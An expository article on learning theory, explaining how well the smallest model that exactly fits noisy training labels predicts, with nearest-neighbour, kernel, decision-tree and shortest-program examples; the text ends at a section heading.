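# Occam's razor in learning theory: how well the smallest model that fits noisy data predicts

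## Models that fit noisy data exactly, and three ways this can turn out

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that accounts for the facts. Learning theory, the mathematical study of when patterns found in examples will hold for new cases, has a literal version, which is to choose the smallest model that fits the data. "Smallest" can mean the shortest computer program, the network with the fewest connections or the formula with the fewest adjustable numbers. When the data contain no mistakes, a short counting argument shows that a learner following this rule predicts well. But real data contain mistakes, and a learner that fits the data exactly has to fit those too. This makes its model larger, and it is not obvious that the model still predicts anything.

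For a long time, most statisticians expected a model that fits noisy data exactly to predict poorly. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) calls this a classical tenet of the field. Then, in the 2010s, researchers found that neural networks could memorise their training data, including wrong labels, and still do well on new cases. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), recalls finding this "very weird, even disturbing", but adds that there were precedents. The original memorising method copies the label of the nearest known example, and a theorem from the 1960s shows that with enough data its error is at most twice the best possible.

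### The learning setting

In spam filtering, for example, the learner receives m emails, each labeled 1 for spam or 0 for anything else. It must return a predictor h, a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every possible email. Each email comes with its label from the same unknown source, independently of the other pairs. The training error of h is the share of the training emails that h gets wrong. Its true error, L(h), is the probability that h gets a new email from the same source wrong. An interpolator is a predictor with zero training error.

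The fresh email gets its label from the same fallible source, so even an ideal filter has some true error. Let h* be the best reference predictor and L* its true error, which we call the noise level. Under random label noise, every label flips with the same probability whatever the input. For example, if an annotator mislabels each email with probability 0.1, then L* = 0.1. The agnostic setting makes no such assumptions. The annotator may mislabel every newsletter and nothing else, or the labels may all be correct and h* too simple to capture them. Guarantees for the agnostic setting cover more cases, but they are usually weaker.

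Some papers measure error against the clean labels, as the probability q that a predictor disagrees with h*. Under random label noise, a prediction misses the noisy label when either it disagrees with h* or the label was flipped, but not both. So the true error is q(1 − L*) + (1 − q)L*, which equals L* + (1 − 2L*)q.

Interpolation is impossible if the data contain the same email twice, once marked spam and once not. *Shortest Program Interpolation Learning* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) therefore assumes that two independent draws never have the same input with different labels. This holds when the input determines the label, however complicated the rule. It also holds when inputs never repeat, which is the only way to meet the condition under random label noise. To allow for this, the paper lets inputs be infinite strings of bits, like the digits of a real number, of which a program reads only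 finitely many. Precise physical measurements come close to meeting the condition. A questionnaire with four yes-or-no questions does not, because its 16 possible sets of answers soon repeat.

### Description length, priors and entropy

We compare predictors by size using a fixed language that describes each predictor in bits. The language is prefix-free, meaning that no description is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where a description ends. The description length |h| of a predictor h is the number of bits in its description.

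If we toss a fair coin until the outcomes spell a complete description, a given description of |h| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|h|). The probabilities of exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1, so the sum of 2^(−|h|) over all predictors is at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, and it lets us treat π(h) = 2^(−|h|) as a prior, a weight given to each predictor before seeing any data. A three-bit predictor gets weight 1/8, and a twenty-bit one gets about a millionth. Conversely, *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) points out that for every prior, some prefix-free language gives each predictor a length within one bit of −log π(h), with logarithms to base 2. Choosing the shortest predictor is therefore the same as choosing the one with the largest prior weight, to within a bit. Using this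 prior doesn't require believing that nature draws the truth from π. The definition also doesn't guarantee a sensible language, since a language can give an absurd predictor a two-bit description.

Errors have a length as well. The binary entropy

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

is the average number of bits needed per flip to record the tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. H(0.5) is 1, H(0.1) is about 0.469 and H(0.01) about 0.081. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and one wants to write down which. The number of possible sets of 100 is so large that singling one out takes about 464 bits, close to 1,000 × 0.469. A companion quantity, the KL divergence KL(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)), counts the bits wasted per flip by a code designed for a coin of bias b when the coin really has bias a.

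*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) proves that every interpolating learner retains exactly the full entropy of the label noise in its training sample. At 10% random noise, this is 0.469 bits per example. So even if the best predictor h* is a program of fixed length, an interpolator's description must average at least 0.469m bits for a sample of m examples.

### The standard advice for noisy data

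Textbooks recommend leaving some labels unfitted. Structural risk minimisation (SRM) trades training error against description length; in the simplest version, the learner picks the h with the smallest sum of training error and √(|h|/m). An extra stretch of program then has to earn its place by removing enough errors. With the right trade-off, or one tuned on held-out data, SRM has an expected true error of at most

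L(h) + O( |h|/m + √( L(h)·|h|/m ) )

for every predictor h at once, where O hides a constant factor. Manoj and Srebro use this guarantee as their standard of comparison, and it is a demanding one. The learner does not need to know which h is good, or how noisy the labels are. Take a filter of 1,000 bits with 10% true error. Leaving the constant aside, the two extra terms come to 0.01 and about 0.03 with 100,000 emails, and to 0.0001 and about 0.003 with ten million. In the limit SRM matches h. If h makes no errors at all, the square-root term vanishes and only |h|/m is left.

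The guarantee compares SRM with short predictors, and the length allowed for these predictors can grow with the sample. It doesn't help a learner that interpolates, because at 10% noise an interpolator's length divided by m stays at or above 0.469 however many emails arrive, so a bound based on length over sample size never shrinks to zero. Two-part-code MDL, which minimises the bits for the predictor plus the bits for listing its errors, weighs length against errors differently from SRM, but it too may leave some labels unfitted. The open question is how much accuracy a learner loses by fitting every label instead of accepting some errors in exchange for a shorter predictor.

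### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by the limit of their expected true error as m goes to infinity. For two classes of equal size, overfitting is benign if the error tends to the lowest that any predictor can achieve, catastrophic if it tends to 0.5, the error of a coin toss, and tempered if it tends to anything in between. They introduced the tempered category largely because neural networks trained to fit noisy labels fell into it. With K classes, the catastrophic level becomes 1 − 1/K; for predictions of a real number scored by squared error, it is infinity. The scheme leaves out only methods whose error has no limit, finite or infinite. "Catastrophic overfitting" has an unrelated meaning in research on adversarial training, which makes networks robust to deliberately manipulated inputs.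 There it means a sudden loss of that robustness during training.

The difference between tempered and catastrophic methods matters most when noise is low. With 1% of labels wrong, a tempered method might have a true error of 2%, which is fine for many purposes, while a catastrophic one is useless.

Nikolaou gives a simple example of benign interpolation, in which a learner fits noisy labels almost exactly and still predicts nearly as well as possible. Each input has one informative feature with eight values and sixteen irrelevant coin flips. Labels flip with probability 0.2 or 0.1 depending on the informative feature, so the best possible error is 0.15. The learner stores its 4,096 training examples in a table. If an input is in the table, the learner returns the stored label. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among the training examples that share the informative feature. New inputs almost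 never match the table, so the wrong labels stored there rarely affect predictions, and the error exceeds the best possible by only 0.001. A decision tree grown to full depth on the same data exceeds it by 0.131. Both learners fit 99.9% of the training labels, and the remaining 0.1% is about what one would expect from the few inputs that repeat with conflicting labels.

Zero training error fixes a predictor's values only at the m training points, and its values elsewhere depend on which interpolator the learner prefers. If the learner prefers the smallest one, there is no reason to assume in advance that it resembles the table with the majority vote. Benign behaviour is also harder to obtain than the example suggests. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, almost all the results establishing it for neural networks concern data with far more dimensions than data points. Mallinar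 and colleagues hold the dimension fixed while the sample grows, which they consider the realistic case.

### The nearest neighbour as a model of tempered overfitting

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the closest training example. It interpolates, since each training point is its own nearest neighbour. Its limiting error under random label noise takes only a few lines to derive.

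Take a new input x, and let x′ be its nearest neighbour in the sample. As m grows, x′ moves arbitrarily close to x. Unless x lies right on the boundary between the classes, h* then gives both points the same answer. The rule predicts the label recorded at x′, which flipped with probability L*. The fresh label at x also flipped with probability L*, independently. If neither flipped, the prediction is right. If both did, the two mistakes cancel and it is right again. The rule errs when exactly one of them flipped, which has probability

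L*(1 − L*) + (1 − L*)L* = 2L*(1 − L*).

At 10% noise, this error rate is 18%. At 1% noise it is 1.98%, nearly double the best possible, and at 40% noise it is 48%, barely better than random guessing. The rule beats random guessing by (1 − 2L*)²/2, which is positive for every noise level below one half. Against the clean labels, the rule errs with probability L*, as often as the annotator does.

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved the general version in 1967. If the flip probability p varies across inputs, the limit is the average of 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 2L*(1 − L*), where L* is the best possible error. In Nikolaou's task, p is 0.2 for half the inputs and 0.1 for the rest, so the average is 0.25. The rule's measured error at 4,096 examples was about 0.27.

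### One setting, three behaviours

The nearest-neighbour rule uses only the closest training point. Another rule uses every training point but gives closer ones more weight. Each training point xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and the rule predicts the sign of the weighted sum of these labels. The weight of yᵢ is 1/‖x − xᵢ‖^β, where ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance from xᵢ to the new input x and β is a positive number chosen beforehand. At a training point the weight becomes infinite, so the rule returns the stored label there and interpolates for every β. This is a version of the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which dates back to 1964. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, worked out how it behaves under random label noise for each β, with inputs in d dimensions.

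The behaviour depends on how β compares with d. The number of training points within distance r of x grows like r^d, so the i-th nearest point lies at a distance proportional to i^(1/d), and its vote has weight proportional to i^(−β/d).

If β is larger than d, these weights have a finite sum. Some fixed number k of neighbours then outweighs all the rest together, however large the sample. The predictor can be wrong only if at least one of the k labels flipped, which has probability at most k times the noise level, and it is certainly wrong if all of them did. Overfitting is therefore tempered, meaning that the error against clean labels does not vanish as the sample grows but is at most proportional to the noise level, up to a logarithmic factor.

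At β = d the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, but only as fast as the logarithm of m. Each neighbour's share of the vote therefore shrinks toward zero as m grows, so flipped labels average out. The nearest m^0.9 points hold about nine-tenths of the total weight. These points are a vanishing fraction of the sample and get closer to x as m grows, so the prediction still depends mostly on labels near x. Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Adam Krzyżak had already proved in 1998 that overfitting is benign in this case.

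If β is smaller than d, distant points dominate the prediction. Barzilai and colleagues give an example in which a small class lies in a central ball and the other class lies in a shell some distance around it. For a large enough sample, the shell's points outweigh the ball's points even inside the ball, and the predictor misclassifies essentially all of the ball. They call this outcome catastrophic, and it happens even when hardly any labels are wrong.

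In their simulations, setting the exponent β too low did more harm than setting it too high. In one dimension, with 2,000 examples and a tenth of the inputs in the minority class, values of β below 1 quickly drove the clean error to 0.1 whatever the noise level. Values above 1 increased the error only gradually, and more slowly when there was less noise. On the surface of a sphere in three-dimensional space, the best β was 2, the dimension of the surface. When the true dimension of the data is uncertain, it is therefore better to guess too high than too low.

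With β too small, the rule had in effect become a trivial predictor, one that ignores the input and always predicts the majority class. Its clean error of 0.1 is far below 0.5 and would count as tempered if the scale for balanced classes were applied literally. Barzilai and colleagues therefore call overfitting catastrophic whenever, for some distribution, the clean error stays above a positive constant however low the noise. An interpolator can do even worse than a trivial predictor. In *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression*, Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024) studied a standard method that returns the interpolating function that is smoothest in a certain sense, with a setting for how far each example's influence reaches. In any fixed dimension, no choice of that setting makes the method benign, and once the noise is large enough, it always predicts worse than a predictor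 that ignores the data.

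## The smallest hypothesis that fits clean labels

Suppose that the annotator never makes a mistake and that some filter h* classifies every email correctly. The noise level is then zero, and h* fits the training data perfectly. The smallest predictor that fits is accurate once there are enough data, because there are few short predictors and it is unlikely that any bad one among them will make no errors on a large sample.

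### The counting argument

If a predictor h is chosen before any data arrive and its true error is greater than ε, it classifies a random email correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. Since the emails are independent, it classifies all m correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). For example, a filter that gets 1% of emails wrong has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of classifying 1,000 emails without an error.

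But a learner chooses its predictor after seeing the data, and it has a great many to choose from. Among a million filters that each get 1% of emails wrong, we would expect about 43 to fit all 1,000 emails by luck. The proof deals with this by allowing longer predictors, which are more numerous, a larger error. Let δ be the probability of failure that we are willing to accept, and give each predictor its own threshold,

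ε(h) = (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the true error of h exceeds this threshold, the probability that h fits the sample is at most e^(−ε(h)m), which equals δ · 2^(−|h|). The probability that at least one of many events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. By Kraft's inequality, the weights 2^(−|h|) add up to at most 1, so the sum here is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every predictor that fits the sample has a true error at or below its threshold. This includes whichever one the learner picks.

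Because h* fits the sample, the smallest predictor that fits cannot be longer than h*. Its true error is therefore at most (|h*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m, which is no more than ε as soon as

m ≥ (|h*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A filter of 1,000 bits is as long as about 125 characters of plain text. With ε and δ both set to 0.01, the numerator is 693.1 + 4.6, so about 69,800 emails suffice. The length of h* accounts for almost all of them, at about 69 emails per bit. Lowering the risk of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only about 900 more. The same reasoning shows that the average true error, over all the samples the learner might receive, is at most (|h*| ln 2 + 1)/m. Manoj and Srebro treat this case as well understood and go on to study noise.

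The proof works no matter which emails are common or rare, as long as the training emails and the future ones come independently from the same source. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. We must also fix the description language before seeing the data. Otherwise, we could memorise the sample in a table and then declare that this table has a two-bit description. Any language fixed in advance will do, but the choice affects the length of h* and therefore the number of examples needed.

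In the worst case, no learner can do much better than the formula guarantees. Suppose one standard email makes up 94.6% of the traffic and 1,000 rare ones share the other 5.4% equally. A description is a string of 1,000 bits giving the label of each rare email. If the true labels were set by coin tosses, a learner can only guess the labels of rare emails it has not seen, and its error stays above 1% on average until it has received about 18,400 examples. The number given by the formula is less than four times that. For other sources, the smallest predictor may become accurate after far fewer examples than the formula gives.

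### Shorter than the data is short enough

The only property of h that affects the threshold ε(h) is its length, so the learner doesn't need the shortest predictor. Ignoring the small term for δ, any predictor h that fits all m labels has a true error of at most 0.69 × |h|/m. For example, a 14,400-bit filter that fits a million labels, a compression of about seventyfold, is wrong on at most about 1% of new emails, even if a 1,000-bit filter would also have fit the labels.

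In *Occam's razor* (1987), Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth used a definition of learning that Leslie Valiant had introduced three years earlier, now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a predictor with true error at most ε, whatever the distribution of inputs. It must also be fast, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size and of 1/ε and 1/δ. Blumer and colleagues proved that any fast method for finding a "nearly minimum hypothesis" that fits the observations gives such a learner.

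Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani make "nearly minimum" precise in a textbook chapter that is also called *Occam's Razor*. Let n be the length of an input and size(c) the length of the true rule c. An Occam algorithm returns a hypothesis that fits the sample and whose length is at most

(n · size(c))^α · m^β,

where α and β are constants and β is less than 1. The condition on β is lenient. Storing the whole sample in a table takes n + 1 bits per example, a length proportional to m, and an Occam algorithm only has to do better than this by a power of m. But a β close to 1 requires a great deal of data. If the hypothesis has 1,000 bits whatever the sample size, 69,800 examples guarantee an error of 1%. If its length is 1,000 times the square root of m, the same guarantee takes about 4.8 billion.

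An example from Kearns and Vazirani, which they credit to Haussler, shows why this leniency is useful. Suppose each email has 1,000 yes-or-no features, and an email is spam exactly when it meets five conditions, each requiring one feature to be present or absent. Finding the shortest list of conditions that fits a sample is a version of the set cover problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact method, but a greedy method is fast. The learner first keeps every condition that all the spam emails in the sample meet. From these it picks the one that rules out the most legitimate emails, then the one that rules out the most of those left, and so on until it has ruled out all of them.

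The five true conditions together rule out every legitimate email, so at each step at least one of them rules out a fifth or more of those that remain. With 10,000 emails, none remain after 42 steps. A list of 42 conditions takes under 480 bits, at 11 bits per condition plus a few bits for the number of conditions. That length guarantees a true error below 3.4% with 99% confidence. The five-condition list would take about 60 bits and guarantee an error below 0.5%, but the learner can find the longer list with a method that is practical to run.

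Warmuth proposed stopping the greedy search earlier, while the list still misclassifies a few of the legitimate emails. The number of conditions then depends on the accuracy we want and no longer grows with the sample. This improves the guarantee for large samples, so leaving some examples unfitted can help even when every label is correct.

### From learning back to compression

Blumer and colleagues showed that compressing the labels is enough for learning. In *On the necessity of Occam algorithms*, Board and Pitt (1992) proved a converse, that for many kinds of rules an Occam algorithm exists whenever a PAC learner does.

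The condition is that the class of rules is closed under exception lists. This means that a fast procedure can take any rule in the class and any finite list of inputs, and produce another rule in the class that gives the opposite answer on exactly the listed inputs. Programs have this property because we can add a line that flips the answer for inputs on the list. Decision trees, Boolean circuits and finite automata have it too.

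The proof turns a PAC learner into an Occam algorithm by treating the sample as the whole population. We give the learner random draws from our m examples and require an error of at most m^(−1/(k+1)), where the constant k depends on how fast the learner's running time grows as the allowed error shrinks. If k is 1 and m is 10,000, the allowed error is 1%, so the learner's rule misclassifies at most 100 examples. We then add those examples to the rule as exceptions, so that it fits the whole sample. The learner's running time limits the length of its rule. With this choice of error, both that length and the number of exceptions grow no faster than m^(k/(k+1)), up to factors that don't depend on m, which is slower than m.

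The exact conditions depend on how we measure size. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, explain that closure under exception lists is enough if we measure size by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a set of hypotheses can label in every possible way. If we count bits, the class needs a stronger form of closure, because the compression could disappear if the description grew with, say, the square of the number of exceptions.

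Board and Pitt's version also had a technical gap. It let the size of the hypothesis depend on the permitted failure probability δ, which the original definition of an Occam algorithm does not allow. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) closed this gap for the VC-dimension version. According to Kearns and Vazirani, a considerably stronger converse follows from Robert Schapire's work on boosting, a technique that combines many barely accurate predictors into a very accurate one.

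Board and Pitt interpret their result as showing that, for many classes, learning is equivalent to data compression. But the proof starts with any learner that already works and compresses the labels by correcting that learner's mistakes. As Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out, the theorem shows that an Occam algorithm exists for these classes, not that it is better than other PAC learners.

### What it costs to find the smallest

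No algorithm can take an arbitrary sample and find the shortest program that fits it. A search could run programs on the training inputs from shortest to longest, but some programs never finish, and no general procedure can tell which ones. The search therefore can't always rule out a short program that is still running, because it may yet produce the right labels.

A short argument shows that no other method works either. Suppose some program could compute, for every sample, the length of the shortest program that fits it. We could then write a second program that searches through all samples, in a fixed order, for the first one that no program of N bits or fewer can fit. Such a sample exists because N + 1 different inputs can be labeled in 2^(N+1) ways, and there are fewer programs than that of at most N bits. The second program then gives each input its label from the sample it found,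 so it fits that sample. Apart from a fixed part, it contains only the number N, which takes roughly log N bits. For large N the second program is therefore far shorter than N bits, which contradicts the fact that no program of N bits or fewer can fit the sample.

With a limit on running time, we can try every candidate program without getting stuck on one that never finishes, but the number of candidates doubles with each extra bit. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

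Finding the smallest hypothesis that fits the data is NP-hard for many of the classes that are closed under exception lists, which is strong evidence that no fast algorithm works in every case. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and almost all computer scientists believe that this is impossible. Keinath-Esmail notes that this hardness was the original reason for developing Occam algorithms.

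A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of finitely many states it is in. Even finding an automaton that fits the labels and is roughly as small as possible is hard. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fitting automaton whose number of states is at most a fixed power of the smallest possible number. This does not quite rule out an Occam algorithm for automata, because the definition of an Occam algorithm also lets the hypothesis grow with the sample.

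Around 1990, Ker-I Ko asked whether it is NP-hard to decide if some program of a given length and running time fits a given sample. He showed that a broad family of standard proof techniques could not prove that it is. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara proved it with a randomized reduction, in a proof that avoids this obstacle. He also proved that it is NP-hard to find the smallest circuit that agrees with a partial list of inputs and labels.

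NP-hardness concerns the worst samples, and typical ones might be easier. Hirahara and Nanashima prove in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* that, when a learner's program may make some errors, approximating the length of the shortest such program to within a certain factor is hard on average exactly when some problems in NP are hard on average. An efficient method for approximating this length on typical data would therefore imply that no problem in NP is hard on average.

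More data can sometimes make up for limited computing time. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes a class of rules, constructed by Decatur, Goldreich and Ron, that a learner with unlimited time can learn from few examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, a fast learner needs many more. Neural networks are usually trained by gradual adjustment, which also avoids searching through programs. But Singhal, Mishra and colleagues report in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) that this method can need exponentially many examples for some families of short programs. They use a large language model to guide the search for a program instead of enumerating all the candidates.

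### Experiments on decision trees

Because the search takes so much computation, direct tests of the smallest-hypothesis rule have used very small problems. In *Exploring the Decision Forest*, Murphy and Pazzani (1994) used decision trees, which classify an input by checking a series of its features. On a massively parallel computer, they built every tree that fitted a given training set, leaving out trees with pointless checks.

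Their main problem had five yes-or-no features, giving 32 possible inputs. The true rule was "X and Y and Z, or A and B", which a tree needs at least eight questions to represent. In each of 100 trials, they trained trees on 20 randomly chosen inputs and tested them on the other 12. Average error rose steadily as trees grew from seven questions to 16. The pattern was uneven among smaller trees. On average, five-question trees were more accurate than four-question trees, and seven-question trees were more accurate than six-question trees.

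Murphy and Pazzani checked whether unlucky samples could explain this. They removed training sets with an unusual mix of labels or feature values, and then chose samples that covered every branch of a correct tree. The smallest trees still did worse than slightly larger ones. Training on 31 of the 32 inputs gave the same result, but this was inevitable. No tree with fewer than eight questions represents the rule, so any smaller tree that fits the 31 training inputs must get the last one wrong.

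When the true rule was just "A", or "A and B", the smallest trees were the most accurate. On a data set about landing the space shuttle, error increased steadily with tree size. Preferring small trees worked well when the true rule was simple, and preferring larger ones worked well when it was complex. Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, reports that Murphy confirmed this dependence in 1995.

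Even for the eight-question rule, choosing the smallest tree was a reasonable policy. In a further 1,000 trials, Murphy and Pazzani compared the smallest tree in each trial with randomly chosen larger ones. The smallest tree was more likely to be the more accurate one, except in rare cases where the sizes differed extremely. But a learner could do better by considering how small the smallest tree was. When it had five questions, as in 351 of the trials, it was the best choice. When it had six, as in 211 trials, a random eight-question tree was more accurate 56% of the time and equally accurate another 21%. Murphy and Pazzani still recommend choosing simpler hypotheses when nothing is known about what kind of rule to expect.

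Webb took trees that C4.5, a widely used program, had built from real data and made them more complicated. His procedure looked for regions that contained no training examples. C4.5 gives such a region the label of its branch. If nearby examples favoured a different label, Webb's procedure added a question and relabelled the region. The new tree gave the same answer as the old one on every training example, but in most cases had about 50% more nodes.

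Webb tested this on 13 data sets, splitting each at random 100 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. He tested both C4.5's full trees and the simplified versions it also produces, which makes 26 comparisons. The larger trees were significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in two. The gains were small. The largest, on a set of heart disease records, was from 72.8% to 74.4%. The evidence is also somewhat weaker than the count suggests, because the full and simplified trees come from the same data, and three of the data sets describe the same patients with different labels.

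Webb's experiment doesn't test the smallest tree, because C4.5 builds its trees one question at a time and rarely finds the smallest. The experiment shows that adding branches can improve a tree when a sensible assumption supports them, in this case that similar cases tend to have the same label. Webb also cites a result more favourable to simplicity, Robert Holte's 1993 finding that very simple rules came within a few percentage points of complex trees on several standard data sets, although they never beat them.

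These findings don't contradict the counting argument, which limits the error of a short predictor that fits the data but does not show that it is more accurate than longer ones that fit. A long predictor has a weak guarantee but may still be perfect. For example, a correct tree gets longer but stays correct if we add questions whose answers don't affect its predictions. Murphy and Pazzani likewise note that the theorem of Blumer and colleagues does not imply that the simpler hypothesis is more accurate on average than others that fit.

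In these experiments, the guarantee was also too weak to matter. An eight-question tree on five features takes about 45 bits to write down: 17 to mark which nodes are questions and which are answers, 19 for the features and 9 for the answers. With 20 training examples, the formula limits the tree's error rate to 1.56, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing an error of 10% with 95% confidence requires about 340 examples, in a problem with only 32 possible inputs. A sample that large would very probably contain every input, and no tree with fewer than eight questions would fit it.

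Webb's trees were in a similar position. On a set of diabetes records, C4.5's full tree had about 165 nodes, and describing it takes more bits than there are labels in the training set of 614 patients. Newer solvers can find provably optimal trees for problems far too large for exhaustive enumeration. But most limit the tree's depth or penalize its size and accept some training errors, so they test trade-offs like those of SRM rather than the smallest tree that fits every label.

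## The shortest program that fits noisy labels

When the labels are clean, the smallest predictor that fits is never longer than h*, so its length per training example shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. With 10% random label noise, however, any interpolator needs at least 0.469 bits per example on average, so the best error bound the counting argument can give is about 0.33. At 40% noise the same formula gives 0.67, which is no useful guarantee because random guessing has an error of 0.5.

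Manoj and Srebro studied how well the shortest-program rule predicts when it fits noisy labels. The rule returns the shortest program that gives every training input its recorded label. The program must be written in a fixed Turing-complete language, which is one that can express anything a computer can compute, as Python can. The preference for short programs goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on inductive inference in 1960. No algorithm can carry out the rule on every sample, but its predictions are well defined and we can prove things about them.

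The proof first constructs an interpolating program, so the shortest one can't be longer. It then shows that every interpolator this short predicts reasonably well, whether or not it resembles the constructed one.

### Listing the exceptions takes too many bits

Let h be a good predictor that mispredicts some of the training labels. The obvious way to make it fit every label is to attach a list of the training inputs where its answer should be reversed. Suppose the training set has 10,000 black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 bits each, and h mispredicts 10% of the labels. The list then holds 1,000 images and takes 784,000 bits. If the first 30 bits of each image were enough to tell the images apart, the list would shrink to 30,000 bits.

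A program with such a list predicts about as well as h, because a new image almost never matches one on the list. But it is far from the shortest program that fits the labels. Recording which 1,000 of the 10,000 labels disagree with h takes only about 4,690 bits (10,000 × 0.469). The rest of the list describes the images, which the program doesn't need to store because it receives the image as input.

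The program cannot use the 4,690 bits directly, because they record positions in the training set, such as the 17th and the 43rd image, and the program receives an image without its position. A hash function scrambles each input into a short code. Storing the labels by code would require a hash function that suits the sample, because any fixed one gives some pairs of inputs the same code and so fails on some samples. The program would have to include a description of that hash function, and it is not clear how long that description would be. Manoj and Srebro instead use a hash function that outputs a single bit, chosen so that the bit is 1 on exactly those training images where h disagrees with the label.

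### Finding the right flips by chance

Suppose a random function gives each possible image a 1 with probability 0.1 and a 0 otherwise, independently of all other images. If h gets one of ten training images wrong, the function has a 1 on that image and a 0 on the other nine with probability 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 1 in 26. A numbered list of a few dozen such functions therefore probably contains one with this pattern, and stating its number takes about five bits.

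With m training images, of which h gets a share α wrong, a random function has the right pattern with probability

α^(αm) · (1 − α)^((1 − α)m) = 2^(−mH(α)).

We therefore need a list of roughly 2^(mH(α)) functions. The index of the right one, which Manoj and Srebro call a seed, takes about mH(α) bits. For the 10,000 images this is 4,690 bits.

The interpolating program contains h and the seed. Given an image x, it returns h(x) ⊕ hash(seed, x), where hash(seed, x) is a single bit and ⊕ is the XOR operation, which flips the answer of h if that bit is 1.

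This works only if the program has access to the numbered list of functions. We can't tailor the list to the sample, because a tailored list would need a long description. A single list must therefore contain a suitable function for every possible sample of m inputs. Manoj and Srebro prove that such a list exists by the probabilistic method. They choose a list at random and show that it has this property with probability above zero, which would be impossible if no such list existed.

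Let each input have b bits, let h get k of the m labels wrong, and set α = k/m. The seeds have

r = mH(α) + log m + log b + 1

bits. Picture the list as a table with a row for each of the 2^r seeds and a column for each of the 2^b possible inputs. We fill every cell independently, with a 1 having probability α. For one particular sample, a given row has the right pattern with probability 2^(−mH(α)). The rows are independent, so the probability that every row fails is

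(1 − 2^(−mH(α)))^(2^r) ≤ e^(−2^(r − mH(α))) = e^(−2mb).

There are at most 2^(mb) ways to choose the m inputs and at most 2^m ways to choose which k of them h gets wrong, so the probability that the table fails on at least one sample is at most 2^(mb + m) · e^(−2mb). Since 2^(mb + m) is at most e^(1.39mb), this bound is less than 1, and at least one table succeeds on every sample.

In the image example there are at most about e^(5.4 million) possible samples, and the random table fails on each with probability at most e^(−15.7 million). The three small terms in r add 24 bits to the 4,690, so a seed has about 4,714 bits. The extra 24 bits are enough to get a list that works for every sample, rather than one that probably works for a single sample.

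### Naming a table without writing it down

The proof shows that a suitable table exists but doesn't produce one. Writing a table out would take 2^(r+b) bits, too many for a short program. Manoj and Srebro avoid this by ordering all tables of the required size alphabetically and referring to the "lexicographically first" one that has a working seed for every sample.

This phrase picks out exactly one table, which a program can find by generating the tables in order and testing each against every possible sample until a table passes. The search always ends because there are finitely many tables and samples, and the proof guarantees that some table passes. The search code is the same for every data set, and Manoj and Srebro estimate that it would take fewer than 1,000 bits in compressed Python or C++. Besides this code, the program needs only the three numbers m, k and b.

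Reproducing the errors of h therefore takes mH(k/m) + 3 log m + log b bits plus a constant. After adding h itself and averaging over samples, we find that the shortest interpolating program has an average length of at most

|h| + mH(L(h)) + O(log m + log b)

for every program h, where L(h) is the true error of h. The averaging step uses the fact that the entropy curve bends downward, so the average of H over varying error rates is never more than H of the average rate.

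For the 1,000-bit spam filter with 10% random label noise, we allow 2,100 bits for the filter, the search code and the logarithmic terms together. With ten million emails, the bound is 2,100 bits plus the 4.69 million needed to record the annotator's mistakes. Every interpolator needs those 4.69 million bits, so the constructed program is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

### What the seed does to new inputs

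We chose the seed for its bits on the training images, which doesn't constrain its bits on new images. In a typical row, about 10% of the bits are 1, so the program reverses h's answer on about 10% of new images, most of which h would have classified correctly. Under random label noise, the program's true error is therefore 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, by the same calculation as for the nearest-neighbour rule.

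The program with the exception list would have an error of about 0.10. The shortest-program rule does not select it because it is more than 20,000 bits longer, even if the list uses only 30 bits per image.

Nikolaou describes this as the difference between storing noise and expressing it. A model stores a wrong label if we can recover the label from the model and the training inputs. It expresses noise at a new input to the extent that its prediction there would change if we retrained it on a fresh sample, which Nikolaou measures by the entropy of the prediction over many retrainings. The exception list and the seed store the same amount of noise, but the list expresses almost none. The seeded hash gives a reversed answer in a random tenth of retrainings, so it expresses H(0.1) = 0.469 bits per prediction, the same amount it stores per training example.

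So far we have described only one program. The shortest program might be a different one of similar length, and it could predict much worse. The 10% figure may not hold even for the program we constructed, because it describes a typical row of a random table, and the program uses a particular row of a particular table.

### A bad interpolator needs many bits

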